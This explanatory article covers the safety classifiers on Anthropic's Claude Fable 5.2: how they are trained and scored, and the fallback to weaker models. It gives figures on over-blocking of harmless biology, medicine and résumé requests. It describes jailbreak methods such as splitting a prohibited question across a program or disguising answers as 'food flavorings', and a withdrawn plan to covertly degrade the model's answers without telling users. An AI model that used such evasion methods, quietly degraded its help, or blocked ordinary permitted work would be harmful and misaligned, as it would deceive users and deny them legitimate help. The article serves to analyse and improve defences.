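# Claude Fable 5.2: fewer blocked requests, with safeguards reported as equally strong

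## What did Anthropic report about Fable 5.2?

Claude Fable 5.2 is a large language model that Anthropic, an American AI company, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic built it for long technical jobs in software engineering, scientific research and finance, and in those fields it is the company's most capable model on general release. A model this capable could also help someone mount a large cyberattack or build a biological weapon, so Anthropic added safeguards against misuse. The most relevant here are classifiers, separate automated systems that judge whether a conversation falls in a prohibited category. When a classifier flags a request, Fable does not answer it, and in most cases another Claude model answers instead.

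The classifiers in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also stopped harmless work, and Anthropic said it was trying to make them more precise. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that, according to Anthropic, classifiers blocked Fable 5.2 from answering about 55% less often than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% on cybersecurity requests and about 40% on biology requests. These figures come from early testing in Anthropic's chat service claude.ai, its programming tool Claude Code, and Cowork, which carries out office tasks. Anthropic also said that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1.

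If nearly all of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity or biology, about three quarters of them were in cybersecurity, because that is the split at which a 60% drop in cybersecurity and a 40% drop in biology average out to 55%. This estimate is rough. All three percentages are rounded, so the true share could be well above or below it. Still, most of the reported improvement probably went to people working with code and computer systems, and much less to biologists.

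### One model under two names

Anthropic released a second model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on the same day. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Anthropic offers Mythos to organizations that apply and pass a check, through separate programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

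Mythos also has safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) described them as more permissive than Fable's, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, and found no other difference between the models. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic began releasing the same model with two sets of safeguards in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It tested the alignment of Mythos 5 at that time, meaning how well the model avoids deception and other unwanted conduct, and expected similar results for Fable 5 because the underlying model was the same.

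The safeguards make little difference to benchmark scores on some tasks. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 74.6% for Fable with its safeguards on and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. For cybersecurity, the page lists only Mythos's scores, including 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports that the test included 1,829 of them. Anthropic wants to keep this kind of ability from attackers, and Fable users are unlikely to have all of it.

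Fable is available to paying customers, including subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans and developers using Anthropic's own platform or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* lists Fable as a standard part of Max and Ultra plans and of premium seats on Team plans, while Pro subscribers and people with standard Team seats pay for it by use. Enterprise customers can also use Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, even if they have not joined the cybersecurity program.

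### What happens to a blocked request

If a user on claude.ai asks Fable to write a working exploit, which is code that uses a known software flaw to break into a system, the conversation may switch to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains this process for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the product page for Fable 5.2 describes the same kind of switch.

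The classifiers check every request, including the user's latest message and any saved memory, attached files, web search results and material from connected services. A page that Fable found in a search can therefore trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The activities that Anthropic intends the classifiers to catch include exploit writing and penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. In biology, the classifiers block a broader range of work, including most research tasks.

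When a classifier flags the request, the software reruns it on a different model in the same conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this fallback as switching to a less capable model. The exploit request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, while a request about designing a virus would fall back to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's Opus models are less capable than Fable, and Opus 4.8 is the weaker of these two. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it.

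The reply won't necessarily contain an exploit, because Opus has its own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a narrow set of higher-risk requests to Opus 5 either fall back to an even weaker model or get no answer. A user whose request fails on both models can reword it and try again. Someone with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to the cybersecurity program.

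After a block, the rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back by hand. The original request remains in the conversation and can trigger the same classifier again, so Anthropic advises editing that message before switching back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to reword the request or send it to a weaker model.

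Developers who reach Fable through the API, the interface for building a model into other software, get none of this automatically. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request by default returns a normal response, not an error, with "refusal" in the field that gives the reason for stopping. A second field usually names the category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the developer's program does nothing with that response, the person using it gets no answer from any model.

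To avoid this, the developer has to configure a fallback. With the simplest setting, Anthropic's servers retry the request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category. A developer can instead name up to three models for the servers to try in order, or have their own program retry the request. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide from the launch of the first Fable, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that no account-wide switch exists. Every call has to include the setting, and it is easy to forget the calls triggered by a retry button or made by an agent to its helpers. The API's response identifies the model that answered, but whether the end user finds out depends on how the developer built the application.

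### Why "refusal rate" is the wrong name

The 55% fall is in blocked requests, not in Fable's refusal rate. A model refusal is Fable's own decision, made in its reply, not to help. For instance, Fable might decline to write a threatening letter with no classifier involved. A block comes from outside the model and can fall on a request that Fable would have been willing to answer. Retraining Fable to be more obliging would change its refusal rate, which the 55% figure doesn't measure.

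Anthropic's API labels a block a "refusal", which makes it easy to confuse blocks with the model's own refusals. Bricken and colleagues state that the two are distinct but that both appear under that label, so a developer who counts "refusal" responses could be counting both. The category field helps to separate them because it names the classifier responsible for a block, though it can be empty.

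The word also wrongly suggests that the user got no answer. On claude.ai, with the standard settings, a blocked request usually gets an answer from Opus. That answer may be perfectly good, or it may be noticeably worse than Fable's on a hard problem. Either way, the user's complaint is about getting a weaker model rather than being turned down.

Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, made a related error in reporting that Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely to block safe prompts by mistake. That would describe only false positives, which are blocks on requests the classifier was not meant to stop, whereas the figure in Pogorelec's account covers all blocks, both mistaken and correct. Most of the eliminated blocks may well have been mistakes, but the total alone is not enough to show this.

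Anthropic has described false positives, or mistaken blocks, in two ways. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as cases where the system flags benign content, while the system card for the same model defines them as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. If a security consultant is blocked while doing a penetration test for a client, the block is a false positive under the first definition because the work is benign, but not under the second, because Anthropic means to block penetration testing on Fable whoever asks for it. The second definition is more useful for judging a classifier because it compares what the classifier blocks with what it is meant to block. It also means that Anthropic can stop a classifier from interfering with legitimate work either by making it more accurate or by narrowing what it is meant to block.

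Two rates describe a classifier's accuracy. The detection rate is the share of prohibited requests that it blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted requests that it blocks. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 100 ask for prohibited help. A classifier that blocks 90 of those 100 has a detection rate of 90%. If it also blocks 99 of the 9,900 permitted requests, its false-positive rate is 1%. Anthropic's 55% compares how much two versions of the system blocked, so it is neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

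Anthropic's second claim is about robustness, which is how well the safeguards hold up against people trying to get past them. A classifier might catch almost every prohibited request written in plain language and still miss one that an attacker has disguised as a school exercise or split into innocent-looking pieces. Such a workaround is called a jailbreak. Because safeguards can have a high detection rate on ordinary traffic and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, a company has to have someone attack them to find out how robust they are.

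Anthropic's two claims need different evidence. Usage records can show that blocks fell, provided the two versions faced comparable requests, but not that the safeguards are equally strong, because a successful jailbreak looks like any other answered request in the records. Switching the classifiers off would also reduce blocks, so the 55% reduction is good news only if the claim about robustness is also true. That claim rests on tests in which people or programs tried to get past the safeguards.

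## How do the classifiers decide what to block?

Anthropic starts with written rules, has an AI model generate example conversations from them, and trains a classifier on the examples. The classifier scores each new conversation, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers a block. Anthropic's researchers published this method in January 2025 and a version that needs much less computing power a year later. Fable's cybersecurity screen follows the later version.

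### From written rules to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of rules a constitution, a word Anthropic also uses for a separate document about Claude's values. The rules list, in ordinary language, the kinds of content the classifier should allow and the kinds it should stop. In the paper's constitution for chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the prohibited list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

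The permitted list is as important as the prohibited one. A classifier trained only on prohibited chemistry might learn to flag every mention of a chemical, and the researchers describe the permitted categories as essential for limiting over-refusal.

A language model then writes questions that span both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers use a model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because an ordinary one would refuse to write the harmful examples. They create more examples by translating the results, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognize a prohibited request in another language or inside a role-play. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless conversations from contractors to keep false positives down.

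Anthropic can therefore change what a classifier blocks without designing a new one. It edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier, as it did for Fable's biology rules in August 2026.

### From a score to a block

The classifier is a language model that Anthropic has retrained for this one task. Sharma and colleagues used two classifiers, one to judge the user's message and another to judge the answer while the protected model was still writing it.

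Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and if the estimate crosses the threshold, the answer stops. Teaching a classifier to do this is awkward because each training example has only one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. The researchers' training procedure penalizes the gap between that label and the classifier's estimate at every token. Over the course of training, the procedure gradually replaces the current estimate with the highest estimate so far in the text, because in real use the system can't take back a decision to stop.

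The threshold determines how cautious the system is. Suppose a request to explain how a famous piece of ransomware worked scores 0.3, and a request to write new ransomware scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the second request, while a threshold of 0.2 would block both. The lower threshold would also catch a disguised request for ransomware that scored 0.4, so a developer might accept the extra false positives.

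Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the classifiers could raise the false positive rate by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against weak jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

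A developer can widen the margin by lowering the threshold or by training the classifier on broader rules. Anthropic has not published Fable's thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how much each method contributed to Fable's margin.

### Strong protection at first blocked almost half of all traffic

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, and estimate that 183 took an active part. The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks are the main worry because building a weapon takes many steps, and someone who gets help with only one still has to work out the others.

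A language model graded the answers against a checklist of details that an unguarded model would usually supply. The researchers estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's. Many of the best attempts reworded a prohibited question as an innocent one, or got the model to write so much that it covered more of the checklist.

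But the prototype also refused about 44% of claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then expanded the permitted side of the constitution, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller classifier model. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% without them.

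The study's two best-known results therefore come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the researchers used automated tests on the version that customers could have tolerated. The breadth of the rules also affected the false-positive rate, which was about 1.74% when the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons rules.

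### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited the use of separate classifiers for questions and answers. One method scatters pieces of a prohibited question through a harmless-looking computer program and has the model reassemble them, so the input classifier never receives the question in one piece. Another has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which an output classifier is unlikely to detect without access to the question.

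These tricks also make the protected model perform worse. On a set of difficult science questions, one lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two scores suggests that a better disguise could reduce the model's accuracy less.

The solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the question. It checks the user's message first and then keeps checking as the model writes. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, compared with 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run because a larger model now had to process every answer.

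### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only the conversations it flagged, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. Together with newer models and other efficiencies, this cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

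They cut it much further by replacing the small classifier with a linear probe. For each token a language model processes, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The model already computes the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

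A probe has to judge a conversation before it is over, which can cause false positives. For example, two conversations might open with the same harmless paragraph about fertilizer, and only one might later turn to explosives. Ordinary training would teach the probe to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful, because half of the conversations containing it are harmful. The researchers avoid this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scores highest for harm. The harmless opening then has little effect on training, but the probe is still penalized heavily for a high score on a harmless conversation. They also average the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training, and use a similar running average in operation, so that one odd word can't trigger a flag.

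The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. If every flag caused a block, scientists would often have harmless requests blocked. In the two-stage system, a flag from the probe only sends the conversation to the second stage for a closer look. The developer can therefore make the first stage sensitive enough to miss little and rely on the second to clear most of what it flags.

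For conversations that reach the second stage, the system computes a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. The researchers found that the two ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, which suggests that one often catches attempts that the other misses.

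To test this in practice, they ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second check therefore cleared roughly 99 of every 100 conversations that the probe had escalated.

The researchers compared four designs. In this table, computing use is relative to the older pair of classifiers, which is set at 100. The third column shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts by attackers.

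| Design | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about one fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, and this saving is the best established of the three results.

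Cunningham and colleagues' final design refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the older design. They also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, which makes the fall look larger, but that figure came from different classifiers and a different sample of traffic. The final design refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Using two stages makes it possible to use a detector that needs little compute but often raises false alarms, without refusing many harmless requests. In these results, though, two stages did not clearly reduce refusals below what a single good classifier achieved.

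The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. At the previous design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced one or two vulnerabilities, so finding one is weak evidence that the final design is stronger. The researchers also report that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the previous design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

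### The two-stage screen on Fable

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a cybersecurity screen modeled on this research. A probe checks Fable's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The screen then combines the results from the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the conversation.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of prohibited cybersecurity conversations and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then had automated attackers look for ways past the classifiers, added their attacks to the training data and repeated the process. Anthropic weighted the data toward long tasks in which Fable works as an agent, running commands and using tools, because it expects large-scale abuse to take that form.

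On long tasks, a block can come well after the start. Anthropic ran the screen on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The screen flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. 10a Labs, one of the outside companies that Anthropic asked to attack the safeguards, found that the classifiers responded not only to risky keywords but also to the overall pattern of an operation, once enough of its pieces had appeared together. Fable may therefore help with legitimate security work for some time before a block interrupts it.

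Anthropic has published less about how its biology classifier works. It describes the classifier as a smaller AI system that has its own constitution and detects both requests for prohibited biology work and harmful answers. Anthropic has not said whether this classifier uses the same two stages.

### What the classifiers cover

The classifiers in the 2025 and 2026 studies were meant to detect help with weapons. Fable's rules are far broader, so the 0.05% refusal rate doesn't apply to Fable. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so that figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% rate.

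The new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. They run alongside older classifiers that screen for a narrow set of requests about chemical and biological weapons.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block |
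| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, breaking out of a virtual machine | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Repairing a known flaw, debugging, analyzing logs, studying how a piece of malware works | Allow |

The classifiers should therefore allow a request to repair a known flaw and block a request to write ransomware. Anthropic puts an activity in the prohibited tier when it is much more useful to attackers than to defenders. The tier still includes some ordinary security work. For example, defenders regularly practice getting past antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks this because attackers do it so often and the potential harm is so high.

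In biology and chemistry, Fable 5 at first sent most requests to Opus. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow group of questions about biological weapons. It said it went further because it had become concerned that well-funded groups would use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. Since the August revision, the biology rules have been much less restrictive about health and education. Fable should answer someone who wants help understanding a blood test, while a researcher working in virology, toxicology or molecular design will get an answer from Opus.

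Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A company could send Fable a huge number of questions and use its replies to build a competitor with similar abilities, possibly without similar safeguards. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way. Such attempts are probably hard to spot from a single request, since the question may be ordinary and only the use of the answer breaks the rules. Anthropic has not explained how its classifier recognizes them.

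The rules on frontier AI development cover work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models. Anthropic worries that Fable could help other developers build powerful AI faster without adequate safeguards. It says the classifiers are narrowly targeted and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

This safeguard originally worked differently from the others. Fable would stay in the conversation but become less effective, and the user would not be told, according to the system card's first wording, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in his blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Someone designing an AI chip could have received poor advice without knowing why. Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback to Opus on 11 June, two days after the launch.

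### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Suppose someone gives Fable a program and asks it to find the security flaws. Exactly the same request could come from a developer who wants to fix the flaws or a criminal who wants to use them to break in.

Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases of penetration testing and other high-risk work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Neither is easy to establish from a conversation, because an attacker can claim to have a client's permission just as a security consultant can, and the classifier can't check with the client.

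Biology has the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Out of context, either project could look like an attempt to make something dangerous, and someone with bad intentions can describe a dangerous project as vaccine research.

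Sometimes the concern is a model's skill itself. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Models of Fable's class did better than specialized protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This ability could help researchers develop treatments, but Anthropic fears it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

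More training can teach a classifier to tell a question about symptoms from a plan for an experiment, but if it has only the text of a request, it has to treat everyone who sends that text alike. Anthropic is blocking high-risk cybersecurity work on Fable for everyone until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Its verification programs distinguish between users who send the same text by checking them in advance.

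To decide whether Fable may look for software flaws, Anthropic uses rules that don't depend on knowing the user's intentions. One is based on how hard the flaw is to find. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, because this helps defenders more than attackers, but it tries to block the discovery of flaws that normally only top experts could identify. This aim is sensible but must be hard to apply, since people may not know how well hidden a flaw is until someone has found it.

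A second rule depends on the form of the program. Programmers write and edit source code, which is compiled into a binary that a computer runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 allows users to look for flaws in source code, a permission added that September, but not in binaries. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. This rule is much easier to apply than a judgment about motives, but it will block some legitimate users, such as a hospital that wants to check an old program it depends on for flaws but no longer has the source code.

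## Why did earlier versions block so many harmless requests?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it knew would block a lot of harmless work. The model was ready before precise classifiers were, and Anthropic chose to launch with imprecise ones rather than wait. Two decisions later that month added to the false positives. Anthropic made a hidden safeguard visible after users objected to it, and it trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way past the existing safeguards.

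### A deliberate choice

At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. In the system card, Anthropic explained that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner and would work on precision afterwards.

The choice was clearest in biology, where Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all questions at launch. Anthropic said in August that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That delay would have affected even people who never ask about biology.

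Anthropic had some evidence that it should be cautious about biology. In one exercise before the launch, six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models. Each pair used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. The pairs took 16 hours to write plans that expert graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

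Six pairs is a very small sample, and none of them worked without the model, so the time saved is based on the graders' estimates. A chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had access to the model with three who had only the internet. The seven did significantly better, though the model made arithmetic errors and could not solve the problems of scaling up production. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts but could probably speed up a well-funded team trying to develop a new biological weapon.

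In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, Mowshowitz argued that critics should compare Fable with Opus, not with Mythos without safeguards, which Anthropic was never going to offer everyone. A user who falls back to Opus 5% of the time is still better off than one who has Opus all the time. Mowshowitz also called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad and wanted Anthropic to cut the fallback rate from 5% to 1% and then 0.1%.

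This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the launch left users worse off. It is a weaker answer to developers whose software gets no response after a block, or to people who paid more for Fable and mostly got Opus. How many people were in that position depends on what the classifiers blocked.

### Cancer, proteins and a résumé

*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected complaints from the first two days. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, wrote that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user reported that Fable would not help edit an application security architect's résumé.

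Mike Famulare of the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling reported that Claude Code switched him to Opus at the start of almost every session. In one session he had typed only "hello!", and he said Fable had not read any files. The greeting is unlikely to have been the cause. The classifiers also check saved memory and other background material, which for a disease researcher could easily include some biology, but his report did not establish what triggered the switch.

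Journalists had similar trouble. For Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter asked Fable basic questions about cancer and got answers from Opus 4.8. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most queries tied to biology work. For Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the writer asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a response from Opus. Fable answered the same question normally by the time the article came out, possibly because Anthropic was adjusting its biology and cybersecurity classifiers that week.

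Some of the criticism came from inside Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The biology blocks and the résumé block had different causes. Anthropic knew that blocking nearly all of biology would produce many false positives, such as blocked questions about proteins, and accepted them in advance. The cybersecurity classifier's block on editing a résumé was unintended.

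### How a low average can hide a high rate

The classifiers could block biologists almost every time and still have an overall rate under 5%, because few users are biologists. Suppose biologists account for 300 of 10,000 sessions. If the classifiers trigger in 90% of the biologists' sessions and 2% of everyone else's, they trigger in 464 sessions, or 4.6%, so a biologist can learn almost nothing from the overall rate about what to expect.

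Anthropic's figure also counts sessions, not people. If each session had a 5% chance of a block, someone who opened 20 sessions in a week would have a 64% chance of at least one block. Many more than 5% of users could therefore have had a request blocked within days of the launch.

Outside testers also found that requests in some fields were blocked far more often than average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, compares results from two companies that test AI models. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable failed to answer nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

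Vals AI scored Fable twice, once with Opus answering whatever Fable did not and once with every block counted as a failure. The overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. To lower the score that much, the classifiers must have blocked well over a third of the questions.

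Long tasks gave the classifiers more chances to interrupt. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on long jobs with checkable results, about 35% of tasks triggered a block, and Fable often switched to Opus partway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those that involved Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the classifiers may not have caused the whole gap.

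### Testing Fable with exam questions

The most systematic public test of harmless questions is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, published anonymously on a site called seconds0. It used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions for testing language models, with 15 questions from each of eight subjects.

The author ran each of the 120 questions in its own Claude Code session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%. As a control, the author gave Opus 4.8 the same questions in the same way, and it answered all 120, so the test setup was not causing the blocks.

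| Subject | Reason for including it | Blocked, out of 15 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No connection with the safeguards | 0 | 0% |
| Philosophy | No connection with the safeguards | 0 | 0% |
| Econometrics | No connection with the safeguards | 0 | 0% |
| High-school biology | Ordinary coursework near a restricted field | 15 | 100% |
| College chemistry | Ordinary coursework near a restricted field | 9 | 60% |
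| College medicine | Ordinary coursework near a restricted field | 8 | 53% |
| Virology | Restricted field | 11 | 73% |
| Computer security | Restricted field | 0 | 0% |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. A blocked medicine question asked which of the senses detect chemicals.

The overall block rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects, and more philosophy questions would have lowered it. The rates for individual subjects are more useful. The classifiers blocked 32 of the 45 questions from ordinary biology, chemistry and medicine courses and none of the 45 from mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, even in a small sample.

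The author puts more weight on the finding that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but this is much less certain. If the classifier treated the two subjects alike, a gap at least as large as 15 to 11 would still occur by chance roughly one time in ten. A real gap would not be very surprising either, since there is little reason to expect a classifier meant to block nearly all biology to be more lenient about high-school topics than about viruses.

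The computer security result is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic told developers. Bricken and colleagues wrote at launch that Fable would fall back to Opus "on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity", yet it answered all 15 security questions. This may be because exam questions mostly ask about concepts, while the cybersecurity classifier mainly targets actions such as writing an exploit. Results were much worse on other security questions, where Vals AI reported a near-total failure rate. With only 15 questions, the true block rate for exam questions could be as high as about 20%.

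The test has other limits. The author used the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random selection, and exam questions are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. So a doctor or a biology teacher can't use the results to estimate how often Fable would have blocked their own work. The author also warns that the results describe the classifiers only at the time of the test, because Anthropic can change them without changing the model.

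In this test, blocked requests returned an error instead of an answer from Opus. The author points out that when several AI agents are working together, one error can stop the whole job. Mowshowitz's comparison with Opus doesn't hold in that situation, because Opus would have finished the work.

### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic originally intended to weaken Fable's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. The first version of the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, gave three example methods: altering the user's prompt, using steering vectors (which push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction), and applying a small amount of extra training to the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

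The reaction was fierce. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

Telling users about the restriction deals with Lambert's objection, which was to its secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was within its power to impose the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, though they could be frustrating. Disclosure doesn't deal with the objection of Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, because he opposed the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the technology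 would still advance and power would become more unequal.

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the safeguard would affect people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Most medical research would not come close to the work Anthropic was targeting. But while the safeguard was hidden, a cancer researcher who got a poor answer had no way to check whether the safeguard was the cause.

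Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the safeguard. When a block is visible, people know immediately that their wording has failed, and they can keep trying new wordings until one works. To withstand this, a visible safeguard has to block a wider range of requests. People learn much less from a hidden one, so it can be narrower and affect fewer people by mistake.

Anthropic gave this explanation on its developer account on X on 11 June, when it announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It also warned that the change would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers, but did not say how many more.

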